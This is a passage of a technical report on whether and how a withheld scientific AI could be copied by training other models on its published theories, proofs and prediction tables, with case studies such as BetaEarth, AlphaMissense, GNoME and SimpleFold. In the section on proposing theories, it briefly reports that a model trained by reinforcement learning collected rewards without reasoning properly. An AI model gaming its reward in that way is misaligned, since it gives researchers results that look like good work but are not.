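An explanation that answers repeated "why" questions, as Bengio and colleagues intended in 2025, resembles the rationales in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment because it breaks a claim into smaller ones that a student can learn separately. In the 2026 design, the system would also give each of these statements a probability, so a reader could see which step was least certain. If the laboratory also released sets of statements that pointed towards a different answer, the explanation would be closer to a trace than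 an ordinary paper is.

The effect of adding summaries of reasoning is the hardest to predict. Adding them to R1's answers raised Qwen's MATH500 score by two points, while adding them to GPT-5.4 mini's answers cut it by almost 49 points. The summaries were more reliable as material for reconstructing the reasoning. Qwen scored between 0.3 and 6.6 points higher with them than without them in all nine comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report. Only ten of OpenAI's October families have such a summary, so for the rest a copier would have to reconstruct the reasoning from the finished manuscripts alone.

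## Running published theories to make new training data

A copier who has read all of a withheld model's published work can still make more training data by applying its theories to new cases. For example, the copier can use a law for how fast carbon burns at any temperature to calculate the rate at new temperatures without using the withheld model, and each result is a new training example.

Bengio and colleagues built the same idea into the scientist AI. They argue that its inference machine could, in principle, learn entirely from synthetic data generated with the world model's theories. They compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. A network that imitates expert games can learn to play about as well as the best humans, but AlphaGo became superhuman because it could also train on new games generated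 from the rules. On this view, the laboratory needs real-world observations mainly to find the theories, and after that, more computing power improves its predictions. If the laboratory publishes the theories, a copier can skip the work of finding them.

### From a published law to a fast predictor

The copier writes the theory as a program that takes a case and returns an outcome, runs the program on many cases, and trains a network on the results. The network can then predict the outcome of a new case without running the program. Researchers call this method amortized inference because most of the computing is done once, during training, and is spread over all later predictions.

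Training the network is worthwhile only if the program is slow, or if it computes effects from causes when users need to infer causes from effects. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. The probability that grass is wet after rain is easy to compute. But to compute the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, a program has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Theories of catalysts have the same problem, because they predict symptoms from causes, while an engineer sees the symptoms and wants to know the cause.

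A small example shows what the network learns. Suppose a laboratory publishes the law

c(t) = 80 × e^(−0.01t)

where c is the percentage of the raw material that a catalyst still converts after t hours. The law has two parameters, the starting value of 80 and the decay rate of 0.01 per hour. The copier computes c at evenly spaced times from 0 to 100 hours and trains a small network on the results. Many common networks compute functions made of straight pieces, so assume that this one joins neighbouring points with straight lines and continues the last line beyond 100 hours. The correct value at 200 hours is 10.8%.

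| Simulated cases | Largest error between 0 and 100 hours (percentage points) | Prediction at 200 hours | Error at 200 hours (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | −1.5% | 12.3 |
| 101 | 0.001 | −0.1% | 11.0 |

Training the network on about ten times as many cases reduces its largest error within the training range by a factor of 100, but barely changes the error at 200 hours, where the network predicts a negative conversion, which is impossible. The copier can easily correct this by running the law up to 300 hours and retraining the network, but someone with only a table of the laboratory's predictions up to 100 hours could not.

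More simulation does not help where the law is wrong. If the metal particles in the real catalyst begin to clump together after 150 hours, a network that matches the law perfectly will still be wrong at 200 hours. The withheld model might have predicted the clumping from another theory.

The same method works for physics, where short equations can require long calculations. Bengio and colleagues point out that exact predictions for molecules are intractable, so researchers approximate them with computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks. The networks need a lot of data, which the equations can generate. But the equations of quantum physics take too much computation to run for large molecules, so chemists use approximate theories instead. A copier with modest computing power might therefore gain more from a published approximation that runs quickly than from a more fundamental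 but slower theory.

The program must also match the theory. The exponential law is unambiguous, but "carbon deposits block the surface" could become many different programs, depending on how quickly the deposits form and how much surface each one covers. If the copier guesses these numbers badly, it can generate millions of cases that are all wrong in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related danger for the laboratory. If it trains on simulations from a single overconfident model, even rare errors in that model can grow.

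### Training entirely on invented data

If a law's parameters are uncertain, the copier can simulate many possible values. Suppose another catalyst loses activity according to the same kind of law, but its starting value and decay rate are unknown. An engineer has five noisy measurements and wants to predict the conversion next week. The copier draws a million plausible pairs of parameters and, for each pair, simulates five noisy measurements and the conversion a week later. A network trained on these examples learns to predict the later conversion from five measurements, without estimating the parameters as a separate step.

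A network of this kind is called a prior-fitted network. The prior is the distribution from which the developer draws the rules, and it represents what seems plausible before anyone sees real data. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. *TabCUQ* (2026) describes how such networks are trained. A simulator draws a rule at random and uses it to generate labelled cases. The network predicts outcomes for some of them, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The simulator draws new rules throughout training. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets and no real ones. The rules behind these datasets were random networks of causes and effects, designed to imitate the noise and complexity of real tables.

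A trained TabPFN can take a new table, such as a list of catalysts with their properties and lifetimes, and fill in a missing lifetime without further training. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026), which uses TabPFN alongside a physical model of nuclear decay, describes TabPFN as mainly suited to tables with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

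TabPFN approximates the same kind of average as the scientist AI's inference machine, but over random rules instead of scientific theories. The network can learn this average from simulated examples without calculating it explicitly. Suppose the copier simulates 1,000 failing catalysts like the one in the first section, using the published weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three theories. Carbon is the cause in 600 of them, and 540 of those recover after burning off. Clumping is the cause in 300, of which 60 recover, and poisoning in 100, of which 10 recover. In total 610 recover, so a network that learns to predict recovery will output 0.61, the weighted average of the three theories' predictions.

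TabPFN's success shows that a network trained only on simulations can make useful predictions about real data. But *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents two newer models trained only on synthetic tables, says that such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. Further training on real data can correct part of the mismatch. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued TabPFN's training on real tables and improved its predictions on a collection of 29 small datasets.

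TabPFN's rules are general because it has to handle tables from any field. Someone copying the withheld model from its published theories of catalysis could use a much narrower prior, in which every simulated catalyst fails for a reason that is plausible under those theories. The resulting network should need fewer measurements than TabPFN to make a good prediction about a catalyst, but it would be useless for most other tables.

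### Checked proofs as a training signal

In mathematics, a copier can use the proof checker Lean instead of a simulator. Lean accepts or rejects any attempted proof of a formal statement, so the copier can reward a student for proofs that nobody has published. This check is also stronger than a simulator's because it confirms that every step of a proof is valid. A simulator shows only whether a prediction agrees with the published theory, which may be false.

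A published theorem is useful even without its proof because it shows the copier that the problem can be solved. For example, a copier who trains a student model on the problems in OpenAI's October release avoids using computing power on the thousands of problems that the unreleased model could not solve.

Developers have trained provers (models that write Lean proofs) in this way for several years. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how the methods changed across versions of DeepSeek-Prover. The first version learned from synthetic Lean proofs, the second added rewards from Lean and a search procedure, and the third learned to divide a theorem into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and used Lean's error messages to correct its proofs.

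The table shows results on miniF2F, a set of 244 problems at the level of school mathematics olympiads. A prover solves a problem if Lean accepts at least one of its attempts. The scores come from *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) and *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), and from two papers on newer provers, *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

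| Prover | Problems solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1 | 50.0% | 65,536 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 62.7% | 102,400 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters | 82.4% | 32 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 88.1% | 32 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion | 86.1% | 32 |
| daVinci-Prover, 9 billion | 93.9% | 8 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Zhu and colleagues list a lower score, 85.8%, for the same Goedel model. Each daVinci-Prover attempt also involves up to 30 rounds with Lean, so it can take far more computing than one attempt by the older provers. Still, a model with 4 billion parameters did better than one with 671 billion from a year earlier.

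Leang and colleagues trained that small model partly on another prover's work. For the easier problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote two proofs of each statement, and the researchers kept the statement only if Lean accepted at least one. Adding harder problems from mathematics competitions brought the total to about 800,000 checked examples. A version of Pythagoras-Prover with 32 billion parameters, the same size as its teacher, reached 93.0%. The filter probably helped, since it removed the teacher's failed proofs before the students trained on them, but the students also had reinforcement learning and further training.

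When Goedel-Prover-V2 or the program that translated problems into Lean failed, Leang and colleagues had other models write simpler versions of the problem. They later generated five variants of each training example, such as a more general statement or a useful intermediate result, bringing the total to about 2 million examples. They didn't put the variants through Lean, but when they checked a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% passed. If the published theorems are too hard for the student model, a copier could make easier ones in the same way, without using the withheld model.

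Easier problems matter because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. Leang and colleagues let the student try each problem eight times and used only the problems it solved between one and five times. Suppose a theorem depends on ten lemmas (intermediate results), and the student can prove each with probability 0.5. It proves all ten in about one attempt in 1,000, so eight attempts will almost certainly fail and the student learns nothing from the theorem. If the published proof names the lemmas, the copier can set them as separate problems. The student then has about an 85% chance of solving each one between one and five times in eight attempts.

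### Recovering failures from finished proofs

Zhu and colleagues used finished proofs to produce examples of failed steps, which publications leave out. They replayed each proof in Lean and stopped at intermediate points, where a model suggested several possible next steps. They ran these suggestions along with the step from the proof and recorded which ones finished the goal, which left more to prove, and which caused an error. Each proof therefore produced many failed steps, with Lean's reasons for rejecting them.

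They also had a model divide proofs into lemmas, and explain and repair failed attempts. Together, these three kinds of data came to about 16 billion tokens. Written mathematical reasoning and records of models working in Lean brought the full training set to 33.7 billion. Versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights are public, produced the new text.

The benefit seems to depend on the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared students trained on the large set with students given only the final stage of training, which used about 36,000 records of successful work in Lean. The large set raised the average score of an older model, Qwen3-8B, on three tests by 13.7 percentage points. It raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B's score on PutnamBench (672 problems from a difficult American university competition) only from 22.3% to 24.9%. The two comparisons used different tests and numbers of attempts, but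 a stronger base model may already have had many of the skills the replayed proofs were meant to teach.

OpenAI's October release has Lean proofs for about 156 of its 372 families. If each proof has 1,000 steps and a copier tries ten alternatives at each step, the release would produce about 1.6 million examples, not far below the 2 million in Zhu and colleagues' search data. But the examples would be much less varied, because they would come from only about 156 main results. They would show which small steps fail within an argument that works, but not why the withheld model chose that argument over another.

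### General models with access to Lean

A copier may not need to train a specialised prover. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models access to Lean and let them keep correcting their proofs until Lean accepted them or the money ran out. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598, at an estimated average cost of $1.08 per problem. The larger Pythagoras-Prover, a specialised model, solved 93, but it used far less computing per problem.

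PutnamBench also shows that withholding proofs may give little protection. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it on a Lean forum, the methods his team tested had solved only 1 of its 640 Lean problems. The team published the formal statements without proofs to reduce the risk that developers would train on the answers. By 30 September 2026, at least four systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems in the current version (*Numina Fuse*, 2026). Logical Intelligence, which developed one of these systems, Aleph, puts its average cost at about $74 per problem (*Aleph prover*). Lean could check attempted proofs using only the published statements. However, solutions to many Putnam problems were already in print, so the models had probably been trained on informal versions of the proofs.

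Research problems are harder. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 targets listed as open and settled eight. Their best model proved 78 of a sample of 100 research problems that people had already solved. Much of the difference must come from the difficulty of the open problems, but the models may also have read some of the known solutions. A proof published by a withheld model would turn an open problem into a solved one, and the copier's student could study the argument.

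The copier could also let a model look up published theorems while it works. Zhu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, and its score on a set of hard algebra problems rose from 19% to 29%. If a copier added a withheld model's published theorems to such a library, another model could use them without further training, but it would not gain the withheld model's ability to find more.

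Lean can only check the statement it receives, which may not express the intended problem. Moalla and colleagues' system found several such statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary assumption, and exposed them with short proofs that they were false as written. A student that trains on many such statements could learn to look for mistakes in the wording rather than do the mathematics. High scores can also depend on familiar wording. When Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F problems, every prover they tested solved fewer of them.

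### Which parts of the scientist AI a corpus supplies

The scientist AI's formula multiplies the probability of an answer under each theory, P(answer | question, theory), by that theory's weight and adds up the results. The copier can get this probability from a published theory for any question they can turn into a calculation, including questions on which the laboratory has published no predictions.

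The laboratory may not publish the weights, P(theory | data). If it publishes only the carbon theory, a copier who simulates that theory will get 0.9 for the catalyst instead of 0.61. If it publishes all three theories without their weights, a copier who treats them as equally likely will get (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4.

The copier can use published predictions to work out weights that the laboratory did not state. Suppose the laboratory also publishes a probability of 0.34 that a microscope will show enlarged metal particles. The clumping theory gives this a probability of 0.9, and the other two theories give it 0.1. If b is the weight of the clumping theory, then 0.1 + 0.8b = 0.34, so b is 0.3. The prediction of 0.61 then fixes the other two weights at 0.6 and 0.1. With 50 theories, the copier would need at least 49 suitable predictions.

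The same arithmetic can show that a theory is missing. If the laboratory publishes only the carbon and clumping theories, the microscope prediction implies a weight of 0.7 for carbon, while the prediction about burning off implies 0.59. These weights can't both be right, so the copier can infer that the withheld model also used another theory, but not what that theory was.

A copier with access to the original observations could instead calculate the weights itself, from how well each theory explains those observations and how briefly the theory can be written. This calculation is demanding for large theories. Bengio and colleagues expect that even the scientist AI may need its own inference machine to estimate how probable the observations are under a theory. A copier would first have to train a substitute for that machine, and errors in the substitute would distort the weights.

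Neither method gives a copier the theories that the laboratory never released, or the ability to propose new ones. In LawZero's later design, a generator proposes hypotheses and a network estimates probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the generator need not meet the same high standards as the network, because the network can evaluate whatever the generator produces. A copier could therefore use an ordinary language model to suggest theories, and would then mainly need a good way to judge them. Bengio and colleagues think that language models may be well suited to suggesting theories, since people write so much about causes and explanations.

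### Teaching a student to propose theories

A corpus of many theories and the data behind them could also be used to train the generator. The copier would show the student the data and train it to produce the theory. The copier could make more pairs by running each theory repeatedly, then train the student to recognise which theory produced which results.

If the corpus describes 20 ways catalysts fail, the copier could simulate every combination of three. That makes 1,140 theories, most of which the laboratory would never have published. A student trained on these simulations could recognise a new combination in real data, but it would not learn to propose a twenty-first way for a catalyst to fail, because no simulation would contain one.

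Experiments on real papers are more open-ended. The student usually starts from earlier literature instead of raw data, and has to produce the idea of a later paper. In *MOOSE-Star*, Yang and Bing (2026) divided each of 108,717 papers, mostly from biology, medicine and chemistry, into its background, its hypothesis and the earlier papers that inspired it. They argue that learning to go directly from background to hypothesis is impractical, because if an idea combines three inspirations from a literature of 10 million papers, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences.

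Their measurements support this. A model with 32 billion parameters, given only the background, recovered the hypothesis in 9.46% of attempts when the hypothesis depended on one inspiration, 1.17% when it depended on two, and 0.23% when it depended on three. Very few attempts at the more complex hypotheses would therefore be good enough to train on.

Yang and Bing instead trained a student with 7 billion parameters on two smaller tasks. In the first, it had to choose which of 15 papers had inspired the hypothesis. Its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 54.3%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. In the second, it had to write the hypothesis when given the right inspiration. Its score for how much of the real hypothesis it recovered rose only from 4.05 to 5.02 on a 12-point scale, while GPT-5.4 scored 7.82 without this training. Yang and Bing suggest that choosing an inspiration draws on associations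 already in the base model, while composing a good hypothesis depends more on the base model's general ability. If so, a copier with a weak base model could not make up the difference by training on more published theories.

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, studied composition by giving a student with 4 billion parameters summaries of two earlier papers and asking for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. Training the student to imitate the real insights helped only slightly, even with explanations written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning worked much better. For each of 10,335 pairs of papers, the student wrote eight insights, and another model scored how similar each was to the real one. The resulting model scored about 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, including in fields it had not trained on.

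He-Yueya and colleagues supplied the right pair of earlier papers each time, so the student didn't have to find them. Gemini models graded both the training and the main test. A model from another developer gave the same ranking, but with smaller differences. Similarity to a real paper is an imperfect measure of scientific ability, because a correct theory that no one has published would get a low score.

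Corpus size also matters. Yang and Bing found that training on composition had little effect until the student had seen more than about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's 372 families would probably be fewer than that, while 5,000 papers from a withheld model would be more. But a copier can already train on hundreds of thousands of human papers, so the withheld model's papers would help mainly if they contained kinds of reasoning that human papers lack. None of these experiments trained a student on theories discovered by a more capable model, so they don't show whether such training would teach a student to make similar discoveries.

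A student that proposes theories also needs a way to choose between them. In mathematics, it can use Lean. In other fields, researchers have tried substitutes based on how other scientists received an idea. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) rewards a student for ideas that a second model predicts will attract citations, which measure popularity as well as truth. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two research ideas will work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to collect rewards without reasoning properly, so the researchers had to train it on examples of reasoning first. A withheld model's published weights could be a better guide than citations, because they would show how strongly it favoured one theory over another. But they would cover only the theories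 in the corpus, so the copier might still have to run an experiment to test a new theory of why a catalyst fails.

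## Scientific models whose predictions were published without their weights

Google DeepMind has several times published a scientific model's predictions in bulk while withholding the model. Anyone can train on the predictions, so these releases are natural experiments in copying a withheld model. They contain numbers rather than written theories, so they most resemble the tables of probabilities that a scientist AI would publish.

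### AlphaEarth and its student

AlphaEarth Foundations turns satellite images into short numerical summaries of places. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it that July and released its output through Google Earth Engine, a service for analysing satellite data. For each year it covers, the dataset gives 64 numbers, together called an embedding, for every ten-metre square of land. A single number means nothing on its own, but similar places get similar embeddings, so a researcher can train a simple program on a small set of labelled fields to recognise cropland elsewhere. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) takes this approach, partly because Google still offered only the embeddings, not a model that others could train.

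In *BetaEarth*, Czerkawski (2026) trained a student model on the published embeddings without access to AlphaEarth's weights. The student takes radar and optical images from the European Sentinel satellites, an elevation map and the date as input, and predicts the 64 numbers in AlphaEarth's embedding of each square. These inputs are public and overlap heavily with AlphaEarth's. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google computed the released embeddings only from images taken by the Sentinel satellites and the American Landsat satellites.

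The training set had 49,991 tiles, each about 10.7 kilometres across. Together they cover less than 4% of the world's land. Training took one to two days, according to Asterisk Labs' *Introducing BetaEarth*.

Czerkawski then compared the student's embeddings with AlphaEarth's on 6,250 tiles held back from training. Every embedding has a length of 1, so their similarity is

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄

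where a is the teacher's embedding and b the student's. The result is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The main version of the student averaged 0.873 and the best version 0.883. A similarity of 0.873 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so the copy is far from exact. Zero is also too generous a baseline, because the student scored 0.541 when it had only the elevation map.

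For classifying land cover, though, the copied embeddings were almost as good as the originals. A classifier was correct 85.6% of the time with AlphaEarth's embeddings, 83.3% with those from the main version of the student, and 84.0% with those from the best version. Stanton and colleagues also found that student image classifiers could perform well without closely matching their teachers.

Some of the disagreement arises because AlphaEarth's embeddings summarise a whole year, while the student processes one date at a time. Averaging the student's outputs over four or more dates improved the match by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the region.

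These figures are preliminary and come from the student model's developer. The project page gives no land-cover score for the same network trained without AlphaEarth's embeddings. Satellite images alone contain a lot of information about land cover, so it isn't clear how much the embeddings contributed to the 83.3%.

The student model, BetaEarth, can process images that the dataset doesn't cover. Google publishes one embedding per place per year, but a BetaEarth user can compute one for a single month or for last week. An earlier version of Asterisk Labs' project page, *BetaEarth*, warned that releasing embeddings instead of weights may still carry risk, but the newer version omits the warning.

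Google released the embeddings under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows this with attribution, and Czerkawski released the student's weights on the same terms. Cost was a bigger obstacle. *OlmoEarth* (2025) reports that exporting embeddings for 100,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels cost $290. At that rate, exporting the student's training tiles would have cost about $160,000, although larger exports may be cheaper per pixel. But exported data can be shared, and Czerkawski used a free copy on Hugging Face. CNG's *Building Frictionless Geospatial AI* (2025) describes another effort to make the embeddings easier to get.

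OlmoEarth, an open model, caught up with AlphaEarth without copying it, by learning from similar satellite data instead of AlphaEarth's embeddings. When OlmoEarth's developers fine-tuned it separately for each of five tasks, it beat the best AlphaEarth result on all five. Nobody outside Google could fine-tune AlphaEarth for a fairer comparison, so withholding the weights put AlphaEarth at a disadvantage in this test.

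### AlphaMissense: a complete table and no known student

AlphaMissense predicts whether a missense variant in a human gene is likely to cause disease. A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that replaces one of a protein's amino acids with another, as in sickle-cell disease. Human experts had classified only 0.1% of the 71 million possible human missense variants when DeepMind published a score between 0 and 1 for each of them in September 2023. Inside Precision Medicine's *AlphaMissense classifies mutation pathogenicity* reports that AlphaMissense classified 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful.

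DeepMind also released the code, but the accompanying instructions list the trained weights among the things it does not provide, with no reason given there. Google DeepMind (2023) at first allowed the scores to be used only for non-commercial research, but the licence in its *Predictions for AlphaMissense* (2023) is CC BY 4.0, which also permits commercial use. The same page invites researchers to email the company for predictions it has not yet provided. This is a narrow form of query access, and DeepMind decides who gets it.

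No model trained to reproduce these scores is publicly known. Few people have a reason to train one, because anyone who wants the score for a human variant can look it up. A student model would be useful only for cases outside the table, such as the proteins of other species or two changes in the same protein. The lack of a known copy therefore doesn't mean that copying failed.

A copier could train on the table's 71 million predictions, about a hundred times the 694,000 answers that the learning-theory example required. However, *AlphaMissenseR* describes the release as covering about 19,000 proteins, or roughly 3,700 variants per protein, and variants of one protein have much in common. For predictions about unfamiliar proteins, the effective number of examples could therefore be closer to 19,000 than to 71 million. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind protein-structure model that AlphaMissense builds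 on, would be a suitable base model, and its weights are public.

Four widely used databases also include the scores, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB*. Developers who train on such databases could unintentionally copy some of AlphaMissense's predictions, as DeepSeek may have done with OpenAI's text.

Other predictors have come close to AlphaMissense without training on its scores. *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* (Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues, 2023) compared it with 38 earlier predictors and found that it agreed better with laboratory measurements. But in a prediction challenge on one enzyme, described in *Evaluation of enzyme activity predictions for variants of unknown significance*, it was the only one of five public tools to beat the top entrant, and the margin was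 small.

*Beyond the Black Box* reports an even closer result on ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AlphaMissense scored 0.983. A classifier that combined several older predictors with structural and evolutionary evidence scored 0.979, and one without the older predictors scored 0.954. But only 15 of the 311 variants were benign, and both classifiers were trained on other variants of the same gene. Both also used AlphaFold 3's confidence scores for its predicted structures, so they depended partly on DeepMind's work.

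In *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model*, Dinh, Jang and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train models from the ESM family, which learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text, on one another's most confident predictions. They report state-of-the-art results on several tests of predicting variant effects. A group with several weaker models can therefore improve them by distilling them into one another, without a stronger teacher.

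A student model trained on AlphaMissense's predictions would probably also learn its mistakes. According to *Making sense of missense*, AlphaMissense classified 15 of 18 benign variants in the gene IRF6 as harmful. In the gene CPA1, it often gave high pathogenicity scores to variants that weaken the protein, although losing that protein's main function does not cause the disease in question. Reproducing these scores would make the student a closer copy of AlphaMissense but less useful to doctors.

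### GNoME: a list of successes

GNoME is a DeepMind model that searches for new crystals. According to *The Evolution of Machine Learning Potentials for Molecules, Reactions and Materials* (2025), it led to the discovery of 2.2 million stable crystals. DeepMind published a large set of the predicted crystals but not the full model.

GNoME belongs to a group of models called interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A list of stable crystals is an incomplete record of such a model. Suppose that the energy of two atoms at distance x is

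E(x) = ½k(x − x₀)²

where x₀ is the distance at which they settle and k is the stiffness of the bond. The force between them is −k(x − x₀). In a stable crystal the atoms are at x₀, so the force is zero whatever the value of k. A student that trains on the published crystal can learn x₀, but it learns nothing about k, which it needs to predict how the material responds to pressure or heat.

The copier can fill this gap by moving the atoms slightly and calculating the resulting forces with standard quantum-mechanical programs. Each calculation is a new training example. The published list would then supply starting points, much as a published theorem gives a prover a target known to be provable.

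A list of stable crystals also omits the unstable ones. M3GNet, an earlier interatomic potential, identified about 1.8 million potentially stable materials among 31 million hypothetical structures. If its developers had published only those, a student model would have seen none of the 94% that M3GNet rejected. The list of crystals also leaves out the simulations behind GNoME. *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) puts GNoME's training database at about 100 times the size of MPtrj, a public collection of around 1.6 million simulated structures. All 2.2 million GNoME crystals would amount to less than 2% of that database.

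No later model is known to have been trained mainly on GNoME's crystals. This shows very little, because developers often combine datasets and may have included them in a larger collection. Several groups have built general-purpose potentials from other data. ALIGNN-FF was trained on a database of 75,000 crystals, and PFP on about 9 million atomic configurations. The 2024 assessment tested ALIGNN-FF and three other potentials but not GNoME, so it does not show how GNoME's crystals compare with other training data.

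### What AlphaFold's predictions have taught

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its weights are public, so nobody needs to copy it, but researchers have trained other models on its published predictions. This makes it a good test of how much a model can learn from published predictions. By 2023, Google DeepMind had released about 200 million predicted structures (Google DeepMind, 2023).

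An early example was ESM-IF1, which researchers at Meta released in 2022. It does the reverse of what AlphaFold 2 was built to do, proposing an amino-acid sequence that would fold into a given structure. The researchers used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 12 million sequences, then trained ESM-IF1 to recover the sequences from the structures. On structures unlike those in its training set, it recovered 51% of the amino acids, almost ten percentage points more than earlier methods. However, the researchers had query access, since they ran AlphaFold 2 themselves.

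*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relied on published predictions. SimpleFold is Apple's model for the same task as AlphaFold 2, with a much simpler design. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a structure that fits the sequence. It has 3 billion parameters and processes the sequence with ESM2, an existing protein language model that acts as part of its base model.

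Its training data combined about 160,000 experimental structures with about 9 million predicted ones. The largest set of predictions merged AlphaFold's database with one from ESMFold, another structure predictor. AlphaFold estimates its accuracy for every part of a structure, and Wang and colleagues kept only confident predictions. For the largest set, they took at most ten additional structures from each group of similar proteins, so that common types would not dominate.

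The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how closely the overall shape of a predicted structure matches the experimental one. A score of 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins, and the CASP14 test used 70 that are generally harder to predict.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
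| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold scored within 0.026 of AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but 0.125 below it on the harder one, CASP14. The larger gap may have little to do with learning from predictions. AlphaFold 2 looks up related proteins before it predicts a structure, while SimpleFold and ESMFold use only the one sequence, and ESMFold also scored far below AlphaFold 2 on CASP14. Like BetaEarth, SimpleFold had less information about each case than its main teacher did.

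Unlike BetaEarth's project page, the SimpleFold paper compares results with and without the teachers' predictions. Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version on four datasets, from experimental structures alone up to the full mixture. Results tended to improve as they added predicted structures. The student therefore learned something from the predictions that it had not learned from 160,000 experiments.

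SimpleFold also did better than AlphaFold 2 at estimating how much a protein's shape varies as it moves. Wang and colleagues compared each model's estimates with detailed physical simulations, and the correlation was 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was closer to the simulations on a different measure, which compares the whole distribution of positions. SimpleFold's training method suits it to producing several possible shapes for one protein, so some of its advantage comes from its design rather than its data.

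### Reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its description

AlphaFold 3 extends the method to complexes of proteins with other molecules. Wang and colleagues describe Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix as reproductions of its architecture. A reproduction can draw on three kinds of public material, and only one consists of predictions. This matters because these models are sometimes cited as evidence that closed scientific models can be copied.

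DeepMind described AlphaFold 3's design in a 2024 paper, so other developers could build a similar network without seeing the weights. They could train it on experimental data from the Protein Data Bank, which makes the structures that scientists have measured freely available. They could also use predictions from earlier models, since many structure predictors train partly on predicted structures, usually their own.

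A successful reproduction does not show how much each kind of material contributed. To measure this, the developers would have to train the same network with and without the predicted structures, as Wang and colleagues did for SimpleFold. Until then, the three reproductions are better evidence about the effect of publishing a method than about the effect of publishing a corpus of results. A laboratory that published its scientist AI's theories but not the AI's design or training data would give copiers less to work with than DeepMind did.

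### Complete tables and selected theories

AlphaEarth's dataset covers almost all land, AlphaMissense's covers every possible missense variant in human proteins, and AlphaFold's covers most catalogued proteins. Such broad coverage lets a copier choose a training set that represents the whole field, so nearly every new question will resemble one in the set. The learning-theory bound applies under this condition, which also explains how BetaEarth could learn from less than 4% of the world's land, and SimpleFold from a number of structures equal to about 4% of AlphaFold's database.

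Being able to query a model adds little when a sufficiently complete table of its outputs is available. *TESSERA v2* (2026) describes how a laboratory distilled its own satellite model into four smaller students, ranging from 1 million to 44 million parameters. The laboratory could have queried the teacher during training, but instead it stored the teacher's embeddings in advance and trained the students on that fixed record, so nearly all the computing went into the students. An outsider with a published table of embeddings could do much the same, but could not get embeddings for places or dates missing from the table.

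The tables are also far larger than any collection of papers. AlphaEarth stores each of its 64 numbers in 8 bits, so BetaEarth's training tiles contained up to 29 trillion bits of the teacher's output. The estimate for OpenAI's October manuscripts was 36 million bits, about 800,000 times less. Neighbouring squares of land have similar embeddings, so the real difference in information is much smaller, though probably still large.

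A corpus of selected theories lacks the representative coverage that Czerkawski had. If a laboratory published 20 theories about the catalysts it found most interesting, a copier would have no representative sample of the field for training or testing the student model.

The expectation that a model will do worse when trained on a selective set of predictions than on a nearly complete one rests more on learning theory than on these cases. The two documented models trained on published predictions, BetaEarth and SimpleFold, learned from nearly complete tables. Nobody has reported training a comparable model on a selective set such as GNoME's, so there is no measurement of how much worse it would do.

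The first of a copier's three targets, knowing the published results, is trivial for AlphaMissense and GNoME because a program can look them up. BetaEarth is the only direct test of the second target, agreement on similar questions, because Czerkawski compared it with published outputs outside its training data. SimpleFold's scores measure its accuracy against experiments, so they don't show how closely it agrees with AlphaFold 2.

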